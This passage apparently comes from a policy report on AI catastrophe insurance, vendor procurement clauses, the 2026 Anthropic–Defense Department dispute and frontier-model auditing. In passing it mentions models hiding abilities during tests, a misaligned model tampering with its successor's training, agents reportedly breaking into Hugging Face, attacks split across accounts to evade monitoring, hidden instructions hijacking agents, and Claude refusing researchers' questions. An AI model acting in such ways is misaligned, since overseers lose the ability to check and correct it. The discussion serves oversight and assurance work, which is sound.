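In 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. That is about one-fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI has grown a great deal since and may have bought more cover. Insurers had refused to offer comprehensive cover, partly because they feared "nuclear verdicts", meaning unprecedented damages against young technology companies.

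OpenAI was therefore considering a form of self-insurance, using some of the roughly $60 billion it had received from investors. Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay for its settlement.

A company that insures itself bears the whole loss, so it has no moral hazard problem. But no insurer inspects it, and it can spend its reserves on computing before any victim makes a claim. A captive, an insurance company owned by the company it insures, keeps the money in a separate account, but its managers still work for the customer they are supposed to check.

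### Six criteria and three losses

An insurer deciding whether it can cover a risk at all needs a different test from the pricing formula in the previous section. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use six criteria, condensed from a list of eight that dates from 1982:

1. The loss happens by chance.
2. Insurers can estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
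3. Losses are independent of each other, so a large number of customers makes the total predictable.
4. The largest possible loss has a limit.
5. Both sides can accept the premium.
6. The customer doesn't cause the loss on purpose or take more risks because it has insurance.

The criteria give very different results for three losses that could lead to claims against a frontier developer. In the first, the developer's coding agent deletes a customer's database, causing a $2 million loss. In the second, criminals find a hidden instruction that takes over any agent built on the developer's model, and use it to steal $3 million from each of 10,000 companies, $30 billion in total. In the third, a user makes a pathogen with a model's help and kills thousands of people.

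| Criterion | Faulty agent | Cyberattack through a shared model | Mass-casualty weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Yes | Yes, for the developer | Yes, for the developer |
| Likelihood and cost | Tests give an estimate | Cost roughly; likelihood hardly | Neither |
| Independence | Mostly | No | No |
| Limited loss | Yes, if the contract has a cap | Only through a policy limit | Only through a policy limit |
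| Acceptable premium | Yes | For part of the loss | For a tiny part of the loss |
| No intent or moral hazard | A deductible helps | Some moral hazard | Serious moral hazard |

The faulty agent is easily insurable, unless the developer knew about the fault and kept selling the agent. But Leung and colleagues put agents with the unsafe design known as the "lethal trifecta", much the same combination that the rule of two forbids, outside conventional insurance. They want controls in place before insurers cover such agents. Without limits on what it can do, the refund agent would fall into this group.

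The shared-model attack is hard to insure mainly because the losses would not be independent. Suppose it has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year, which makes the expected annual loss $150 million. An insurer that promised to pay the full $30 billion would need nearly that much money available, and if investors wanted 8 per cent a year for it, the capital alone would cost about $2.4 billion a year. The developer would pay 16 times the expected loss before the insurer covered any of its other costs.

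Leung and colleagues regard this kind of concentration as the only new problem among the cases at the edge of insurability. Insurers would still be exposed if the developer's own policy excluded the event, because many of the 10,000 companies would claim on their cyber policies.

An attack with the weapon can meet the criterion on intent even though somebody made the weapon deliberately, because the criterion concerns the policyholder and the developer didn't intend the attack. Insurers already cover companies that carelessly fail to prevent another person's crime. Moral hazard is the bigger worry, because the developer decides when a model is safe enough to release.

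A policy limit would solve part of the problem. An insurer could offer the developer $1 billion of cover against the weapon. If the yearly chance of an attack were 0.1 per cent, the expected claim would be $1 million a year and the capital would cost about $80 million, which a frontier developer could afford. But if the attack caused $500 billion of harm, the policy would pay 0.2 per cent of it. "Uninsurable" therefore usually means that nobody will insure the whole loss, though insurers can still cover part of it.

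Insurers don't yet seem to be seeking to cover frontier developers against catastrophe. Leung and colleagues found AI insurers specialising in model errors, false answers, copyright, autonomous systems and deepfakes. Their map relies on insurers' public statements and counts marketing claims as evidence of cover, so if anything it should overstate what is on sale.

### How large a loss private insurers could carry

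Today's largest AI policies have limits of about $50 million. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing. A company would reach that total by combining policies from several insurers.

A loss in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain even that larger market. Trout and colleagues say that covering societal-scale losses, above roughly $50 billion, will require new institutions. They suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

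They also worry that insurers could suddenly withdraw cover after the first disaster. Even a bank with no connection to it could lose its AI cover the following month. A catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off both a slowdown and a withdrawal of cover. That is a worst case that depends on several things going wrong together, but losing cover has disrupted the economy before. The collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

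Hunton thinks insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale, and advises companies to prepare for losses that are severe but insurable. That is sensible advice for the bank, but for a frontier developer, catastrophe insurance would be valuable mainly if the insurer made a disaster less likely.

### Why $200 billion of assets isn't enough

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court might order it to pay. A $50 million claim can make a small vendor judgment-proof, and a large enough disaster can do the same to a very large company.

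Suppose a developer has $200 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. The expected cost to everyone is:

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million a year

The developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected cost is:

0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year

The developer bears only 40 per cent of the expected cost of a catastrophe, or $200 million of the $500 million a year. A safety programme that removed the risk completely for $300 million a year would leave the world $200 million a year better off. But the developer would spend $300 million to save $200 million, so it would turn the programme down if it cared only about money.

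Legal uncertainty widens the gap. Victims would have to convince a court that the developer was responsible, even though the attacker might also have used textbooks or another company's model. If they had an even chance of winning, the developer's expected cost would fall to $100 million, or 20 per cent.

Anthropic's real finances are of the same order of magnitude. On 30 September 2026 it had $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. It also had $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. After a disaster, suppliers with unpaid contracts would probably compete with the victims for the same money.

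Anthropic is worth far more than its cash. Its planned share sale would raise up to $64.35 billion and value the company at up to $1.405 trillion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. In principle, a company worth that much could pay $500 billion by selling more shares, and it would then bear the whole expected cost. In practice, its value depends on future sales and might not survive a mass killing that investigators had traced to its model. The prospect of losing that value gives the owners a strong reason to be careful, but the reason doesn't grow with the number of victims, because they have nothing more to lose once the company is worthless.

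Trout points out that this calculation leaves out another pressure on developers, since safety research is expensive at the start and benefits rivals who paid nothing for it. Even if its policy were small compared with the possible loss, an insurer might counter that pressure, along with competition and founders' overconfidence, by insisting on tests that an optimistic founder thought unnecessary.

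### What the remedies would change

The next table shows several remedies applied to the same $500 billion loss, assuming that a court holds the developer liable and that the insurer's premium rises and falls with the developer's risk.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost the developer bears | Share of the total | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200 million | 40% | $200 billion |
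| A $2 billion policy | $202 million | 40.4% | $202 billion |
| $50 billion from a mutual | $250 million | 50% | $250 billion |
| Government pays everything above $10 billion and never asks for it back | $10 million | 2% | $500 billion |
| $50 billion from a mutual; government pays above $250 billion | $250 million | 50% | $500 billion |

Requiring every AI company to buy a small, ordinary insurance policy would do little about catastrophe. The two government arrangements would pay victims the same amount, but the first would remove almost all of the developer's financial reason to prevent the disaster. The second would preserve that reason because it would pay only after the developer's own money and the mutual's had run out.

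### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout wants legislators to require a few major developers to carry catastrophe insurance, covering only the extreme risks that ordinary policies exclude. The mandate would bar pure captives and encourage the developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. He prefers this to a broad, shallow mandate.

In a mutual, each developer would pay for the others' disasters. If OpenAI planned to release a model without adequate tests, Anthropic and Google would have a financial reason to object. The mutual could refuse cover until its inspectors had seen the test results. It could also pay for safety research, since every member would benefit. A single insurer wouldn't have to relax its requirements to keep customers, as Trout and colleagues think competing cyber insurers did.

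Trout also favours liability rules that make the developer pay without proof of fault, or make it the only company that pays. The first rule would help victims, who might never get enough evidence about how a company tested its model. The second would spare them from also having to sue the vendor and the bank, but it would protect a vendor that had carelessly switched off the model's safeguards. A mutual could reduce that problem by recovering money from such a vendor, if the law allowed it.

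He discusses three objections to the plan. One is that nobody can price the risk. That is true, and a mutual with perhaps five members would be too small to average out its mistakes. But it could still require sensible controls, as cyber insurers do, and its inspections would matter more than the premium, which for a rare event would be partly guesswork.

Another objection is that a mutual owned by the developers might prefer to lobby for limits on lawsuits rather than for stricter safety rules. Insurers sometimes campaign for stricter rules, but they also save money when legislators make it harder for victims to sue.

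Insurance could also crowd out direct safety rules, because legislators might decide that insurers are already handling the problem. The US federal government has already scaled back its rules, so insurance has less to displace there. A state law such as California's Senate Bill 53 would be more at risk.

A mutual's members are fierce competitors, and they would have to let its inspectors see their most valuable secrets. They would also all save money if the mutual set easy requirements, so they might be happy with lenient inspections. Independent directors and a regulator with access to inspection reports would help.

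This remedy has the best chance of making developers safer, but the market won't produce it on its own. Trout himself thinks it is unlikely without a mandate, and political support for AI safety rules was declining when he published the proposal in 2025.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors instead of insurers. Suppose a mutual sells $5 billion of three-year bonds and keeps the money in safe investments. The investors earn a high rate of interest and get their $5 billion back unless a catastrophe happens, in which case the mutual uses the money to pay claims.

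A catastrophe bond's money is set aside in advance, so victims don't depend on anyone's solvency. But the contract must define the event precisely. An earthquake bond can pay out when instruments record a certain magnitude at a certain place. To trigger an AI bond, somebody would have to establish that a particular model helped make the weapon used in an attack, which might take years in court. A bond that paid whenever an attack killed more than, say, 1,000 people would pay sooner, but it would also cover attacks that had nothing to do with AI and so would cost more.

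Bond investors would do little to make developers safer, because they don't normally carry out inspections. Prices might help a little. If investors demanded 15 per cent interest on one developer's bond and 8 per cent on another's, directors and customers would probably want to know why. That would require informed investors and a separate bond for each developer, since a single bond for the whole mutual would hide the difference.

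### Government backstops and the CSIS proposals

Under a backstop, the government agrees to pay losses above a set level. The United States created one for terrorism in 2002, after insurers withdrew, and the program still covers part of the largest insured losses. Of the remedies discussed here, only a backstop could plausibly pay for a $500 billion disaster, because a government can borrow far more than any insurer.

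The weakness of a government backstop is what Trout calls charity hazard, meaning that a company takes less care because it expects the government to rescue it. Refusing to create a backstop doesn't remove the hazard, because a frontier developer with most large companies and several government departments among its customers might reasonably expect help anyway. A written scheme could at least set conditions in advance. It could cover only losses beyond the developer's own assets, charge the developer a fee and let the government recover what it paid. It could also exclude a developer that skipped agreed tests, provided that the government still paid the victims.

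Allen proposes four policy interventions to build a robust American AI insurance market, in which insurance would be "an accelerator, not a brake" on adoption. That aim suits the bank and its vendor, who need cover to go ahead with the refund agent. More cover would make frontier developers safer only if it came with conditions, because plentiful cheap cover without them would help adoption but weaken the incentive to take care.

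### What the nuclear industry's scheme achieved

American nuclear power is the closest precedent for combining these remedies. In 1957 private insurers could offer only about $60 million of cover for a reactor, and electricity companies were reluctant to build without more. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added up to $500 million of government cover. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with payments from the industry.

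Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear site must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, for a total of about $16 billion. The operator's cover also pays for mistakes by its suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault. Above that total, the Act limits the industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide what to do.

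The scheme has paid victims adequately so far, but it has never faced a very large accident. Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, and no accident has triggered the payments from other operators.

The effect of nuclear insurance on safety is harder to judge. Insurers inspect plants and adjust their prices. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another, which suggests they understood how much one company's accident could hurt the rest. Public embarrassment and the threat of new rules probably motivated them at least as much as the insurance did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every reactor and can shut one down, whereas no equivalent body licenses frontier models.

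Like the backstop that starts at $10 billion, the liability limit weakens the incentive to prevent a disaster. If a company with one reactor caused a $500 billion disaster, it would owe about $160 million beyond its insurance, though it would also lose the reactor. Supporters of the Act can argue that nobody would have built the reactors without the limit, but this argument is much weaker for frontier developers, which have already built their models without one.

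Frontier developers could pay far more per company than nuclear operators. If five developers each agreed to pay up to $20 billion after a disaster, victims could draw on up to $100 billion, about six times what the nuclear industry has promised. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover its share more than six times over.

Working out who should pay would be harder than after a nuclear accident, which happens at a known plant with a known owner. An attacker might have put one question to each of three companies' models and taken the rest from scientific papers. Or the attacker might have used a model whose developer had published its weights, so that no company was running it or could have switched it off.

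## Writing AI safety requirements into purchases

The bank's contract is with the vendor of its refund agent, however much insurance a frontier developer carries. The bank has the most influence over the vendor just before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. A careful buyer sends a questionnaire, asks for evidence to support the answers, writes the important answers into the contract, monitors the agent after launch and plans in advance how to leave the vendor.

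### The questionnaire and the evidence behind it

Vendors like standard questionnaires because they can reuse their answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) has 320 questions that follow the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire from Shared Assessments, an industry group, has versions of 128, 627 and 1,936 questions, according to State of AI, an unsigned online digest. Universities use HECVAT, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, which added questions on AI and privacy in February 2025, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025).

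At five minutes a question, the vendor would need about 11 hours to complete the shortest SIG and 161 hours to complete the longest, and someone at the bank would then have to read the answers. HECVAT avoids some of this work by making its AI section conditional, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*. Vendors of ordinary software can skip the section, but a vendor that doesn't disclose its AI would presumably skip it too.

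A typical question comes from ProcessUnity, which sells software for checking suppliers: "Is there a process in place to log all AI model versions". The vendor can truthfully answer "yes" and tell the bank almost nothing. In a good answer, the vendor names the model and version the refund agent uses today, gives the date of the last change and who approved it, and attaches a page of the log. The vendor also says whether the log records changes the model's developer makes.

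The Cloud Security Alliance gives "Implement model integrity checks" as an example of a control its questionnaire covers. A vendor that runs a model on its own machines can compare the model's files with the approved copy. The refund agent's vendor rents its model, so it can't do this. It could say so, attach whatever the developer publishes, and describe a fixed set of test messages it sends every day to see whether the replies have changed.

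The vendor can draw on documents it already has to answer the SIG. The 2026 edition makes AI governance a standard requirement, according to Mitratech's *SIG 2026*, and Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* links the questions to ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. A good answer on governance names the person who accepts the agent's risks and cites the relevant line in the statement of applicability. ProcessUnity also has a question on data retention, and the bank should expect the answer to give separate retention periods, in days, for the vendor and the model's developer.

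The bank can't check every answer, so it should ask for documents supporting the few that could harm it most if wrong. For the refund agent, the obvious choices are the results of the latest attack test on the current version and proof that the payment program refuses ineligible refunds.

A vendor can't always pass its own supplier's evidence on to buyers. The University of Massachusetts requires a completed HECVAT questionnaire from every supplier with an AI product. Amazon's cloud business has completed one, but Fassinger, who works there, writes that its answers are confidential and that customers shouldn't use them to fill in their own. That is partly reasonable, since Amazon's answers describe Amazon's systems. But a small vendor whose product runs on those systems has to describe them from public documents.

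### Five clauses

A vendor's questionnaire answers are binding only if the contract refers to them. The bank could attach the answers and have the vendor promise that they are true and will stay true, but five subjects need their own clauses.

| Clause | A version that helps the bank | A version that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions, tools or spending limits | Notice of "material" changes, as the vendor judges them |
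| Incident reporting | A report within 24 hours of discovery, including incidents at suppliers | A report "without undue delay" |
| Audit rights | A tester the bank picks may attack the agent yearly and after any incident | The bank may read the vendor's SOC 2 report |
| Limits on data use | Neither the vendor nor its suppliers may train models on the bank's conversations | The same promise from the vendor alone |
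| Indemnity | The vendor pays for wrong refunds up to the limit of its insurance | The vendor pays up to three months' fees |

Reporting deadlines add up along the chain. If the developer has 72 hours to tell the vendor about a fault and the vendor has another 72 to tell the bank, the bank may not hear about it for six days, while the agent keeps paying refunds. The bank needs its own right to switch the agent off without waiting for a report.

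### From the bank to the vendor to the developer

The vendor can give the bank 30 days' notice only if the model's developer notifies the vendor early enough. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its published policy to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. With that much notice, the vendor could spend 20 days testing a replacement and still notify the bank 40 days before the retirement.

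Retirement is easier to handle than the updates developers make to models in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered dated versions, which are meant to stay the same, alongside general names that move to the newest version. The bank can get much of what it wants by requiring the vendor to use a dated version, which costs the developer nothing. It should allow an exception for urgent security fixes, because a 30-day notice period would delay them by 30 days.

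Liability is much harder to pass on to the model's developer. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms limited most liability to the fees a customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the bank's vendor pays its developer $300,000 a year on such terms, and a faulty model causes $4 million of wrong refunds. The vendor owes the bank $4 million but can recover at most $300,000 from the developer. If the vendor has $2 million of its own and no insurance, the bank loses at least $1.7 million despite its indemnity clause.

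A large AI vendor has little reason to negotiate with a small customer. CNN Chile put Anthropic's revenue to September 2026 at about $33.2 billion, so a $300,000 customer would account for less than 0.001% of it. A customer's reputation can sometimes make up for its size. EDUCAUSE Review's *AI Procurement in Higher Education* gives the example of Lila, who easily won special deals at a prestigious research university because vendors liked to advertise the connection. At the smaller Middlevale, she has nothing comparable to offer.

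### Monitoring and leaving

After launch, the bank can match every refund to an order, because both leave records. Wrong answers about refund policy are harder to find, since someone has to read the conversations.

Suppose the contract allows two wrong answers per 1,000 conversations. The bank reads 2,000 conversations a month, expects about four wrong answers and complains if it finds eight or more. A vendor exactly at the limit would trigger a complaint by chance in about 5 per cent of months. But if the true error rate doubled, the bank would complain in only about 55 per cent of months. If it read 10,000 conversations a month and complained at 29 or more wrong answers, it would catch the doubled rate about 97 per cent of the time. Software could sort the conversations first and leave the doubtful ones for staff.

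The contract should let the bank leave without a penalty if the vendor breaks the limit, changes the model against the bank's wishes or loses a certificate the tender required. That right is of little use unless the bank also has its logs in a usable format and enough trained staff to handle refunds by hand for a while.

### Rules for public buyers

Governments can set one contract policy for hundreds of purchasing departments. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs federal agencies, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that agencies buy from. The European Commission has published model clauses for public buyers, and the UK government mostly gives advice.

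| Document | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21, April 2025 | Binds federal agencies | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" uses |
| OMB memorandum M-25-22, April 2025 | Binds agencies when they buy AI | Avoid dependence on one vendor; no training of commercial models on non-public government data without consent |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04, December 2025 | Binds agencies that buy language models | Contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality |
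| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Proposal, revised June 2026 | Protection of government data in language models |
| EU model clauses, revised 2025 | Voluntary | Terms that follow the AI Act, with a lighter version for systems that aren't high-risk |
| UK procurement guidance, 2020 onwards | Advice | Assess impact first; avoid opaque systems and dependence on one vendor |

The March draft of GSA's AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI. Contractors would have had to disclose the AI systems they used, and GSA could have added the clause to existing contracts, according to Fox Rothschild (2026). Crowell & Moring warned in *AI for Government* (2026) that the clause would also override the seller's own commercial terms on AI. GSA first allowed two weeks for comments. It then extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause, according to GovWin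 IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

The June version is narrower and covers only language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to industry, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ends the contract. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, call it a proposed rule, while BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* describes it as an advance notice, which comes before formal rulemaking and, like a proposed rule, does not bind contractors.

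Letson and colleagues say the duties must pass down the whole supply chain, including to model developers that have no contract with the government. A contractor would have to get its developer to accept the terms or lose the sale. The bank can't get a developer to accept such terms, but a government with enough contractors might, because the developer would hear the same demand from all of them.

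The requirements themselves are less ambitious. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes duties on data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. M-26-04 may come closer to addressing catastrophic risk from frontier models, though unintentionally, because it directs agencies to obtain documents such as a model's system card, where frontier developers usually report their tests for dangerous capabilities.

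### The Defense Department's demand for fewer limits

In the largest dispute over an AI contract in 2026, the buyer wanted to remove safety restrictions. The buyer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

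In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include a similar term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

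The department held that no vendor should have a veto over lawful military operations. It said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a military can't plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A model that refused an order during an operation could lead to deaths.

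On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and in early March the department formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

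Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had misused a defence procurement law. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She also said the department was still free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act as not requiring bad intent. The court thought it reasonable to worry about a model that might refuse to cooperate, and pointed to a case where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting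 judge thought the law did require malice.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. In the meantime the designation stands, and the department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

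The department had a legitimate interest in knowing that its software would work, and it could have protected that interest by changing suppliers. Punishing the supplier as well makes it riskier for every developer to set safety conditions. In California, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of the $200 million agreement. Hegseth told Anthropic that plenty of other vendors had never raised the same concerns, so a developer that wants to keep such conditions has to expect competitors to sell without them.

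### Whether buyers ask about catastrophic risk

There is little evidence on what private buyers ask for. State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* cites a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations, which it attributes to the ethics company Ethisphere and its partners. Only 15 per cent, or about 20 organisations, had AI clauses in their vendor codes of conduct, and 14 per cent had audited at least half their vendors. The digest's headline claim that 85 per cent lack adequate safeguards appears to be the share without AI clauses in those codes. A company could set strict AI terms in its contracts without mentioning AI in its code of conduct, so the 15 per cent figure may understate what buyers do.

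The questionnaire items described above concern records, data and governance. Tripwire lists impact assessments among the AI Controls Matrix's requirements. These assessments cover societal effects, so a vendor could choose to raise weapons or loss of control in them, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001. In the Defense Department dispute, the seller proposed the limit on lethal autonomous warfare and the buyer rejected it.

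The bank could ask the vendor who tested this exact model version for help with weapons and cyberattacks and for attempts to evade control, and what result would have stopped its release. A good answer would name the tests and the version, identify any outside tester and cite the developer's published threshold, rather than just say "Our provider has safety filters." If the developer's system card covers that version, the vendor could answer in a few minutes by forwarding it.

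A developer would hardly notice a question from a single bank. If Shared Assessments put the same question in its SIG questionnaire, thousands of vendors might forward it to the same few developers, who would then find it easier to publish a full answer than to reply to each vendor. Buyers would still rely on the developers' own accounts of their tests.

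## Auditing a frontier developer's catastrophic-risk controls

The bank can ask a developer about its tests for weapons risks, but it has to take the answer on trust unless an outsider has checked it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors with deep access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Nobody had done this in full by January 2026, though a few assessments had reached the lowest of the proposal's four levels.

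### What an auditor has to examine

An audit should start with the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. The auditor needs private tests of its own, because a developer could train its model on questions known in advance. It also needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, since a model that won't discuss a pathogen may still be able to explain how to make one, and a clever user might get round the refusal. Even then, the model may be capable of worse behaviour than the auditor finds, and it may detect a test and hide its abilities. The auditor should also repeat some of the developer's tests and confirm that customers are using the version the developer tested.

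The auditor next examines the safeguards, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts. Filters are fairly easy to examine, because the auditor can switch them off and compare the results. Monitoring is harder to examine, partly because attackers have split harmful projects into innocent-looking pieces spread over several accounts. An auditor whose account is exempt from monitoring can't find out whether the developer would notice this. An auditor using an ordinary account may break the terms of service, so it needs written protection from suspension and lawsuits.

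Developers also use their newest models internally, often long before selling them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise at this stage, for example if a misaligned model tampered with the training of its successor. Testing only the final version, shortly before release, would come too late. Apollo cites a 2026 incident that began much earlier in development, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

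The auditor also has to examine how the developer protects its models' weights. A secure public service is little evidence that the weights are secure, since they and the training machines may have weaker defences. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the number as typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. An auditor who sampled those systems by hand would have found a small fraction of the issues.

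Finally, the auditor assesses whether the developer would actually halt training or a release. The auditor can read release checklists, minutes and records of staff concerns, and check whether managers set their threshold before they saw the test results. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. An auditor would ask what "satisfied" means, who decides, and whether the company recorded both in November.

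An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead. The developer may control its public model well but have an internal model with wider permissions that the audit did not cover, or it may relax a filter the week after the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore treats the whole company, rather than a single model, as the subject of the audit.

### Access, from the public interface to internal records

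| Type of access | What the auditor sees | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's replies to the auditor's inputs | Abilities and failures that appear in ordinary testing |
| Grey-box | Also some inner workings, such as the model's written reasoning | Whether the model hides what it can do |
| White-box | Also the weights, architecture and all internal computations | The model itself, without relying on its replies |
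| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, versions without refusals, company records | The developer's claims and decisions |

At the start of 2026, most evaluators had only black-box access, often the same as any customer's. A few could test a model before release, but rarely more than a few weeks before. Some developers slowed testing severely by limiting the number of requests, or changed the model during testing, which made the earlier results useless.

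To prevent leaks, developers could lend auditors monitored laptops or let them work only on company premises. Companies considering a merger similarly use a "clean team", which reads the other side's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Auditors also need to keep their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on them. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

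### Who did the work, and who paid

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI at the start of 2026. Philanthropists and the developers themselves paid for most of the private work.

The UK's AI Security Institute was the largest of the specialist bodies, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year from the government. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, with deeper access than most private evaluators had. Because it was publicly funded, it did not depend on developers' fees, but it still relied on developers to give it access.

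Apollo Research, which has about 15 to 20 staff, specialises in assessing whether models deceive people. It also offers monitoring software called Watcher, so readers of its assessments have reason to ask whether the developer is a customer.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley with 21 to 50 staff, has the longest public record of reading developers' internal material. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models, including the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. It has also read an unredacted safety document to tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

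In autumn 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. The estimate depends on data Anthropic supplied, but nobody could have made it without access to the company. It matters for catastrophic risk because faster progress leaves less time to test each model.

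The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that studies how to make AI audits effective and universal (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). Its co-founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI often appears alongside these evaluators but doesn't perform audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. By its launch in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies (The Decoder). It accepts free use of developers' models but not their money (TBPN Digest, *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute*, 2026).

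AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* lists AIUC among AVERI's donors, and two AIUC employees are co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI led. AIUC would gain if insurers started asking for audits, so the proposal's optimism about insurance warrants some caution.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The costs and dates are loose estimates from January 2026.

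| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Replies from several versions of one system; a few internal documents; some key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Problems in areas it didn't sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
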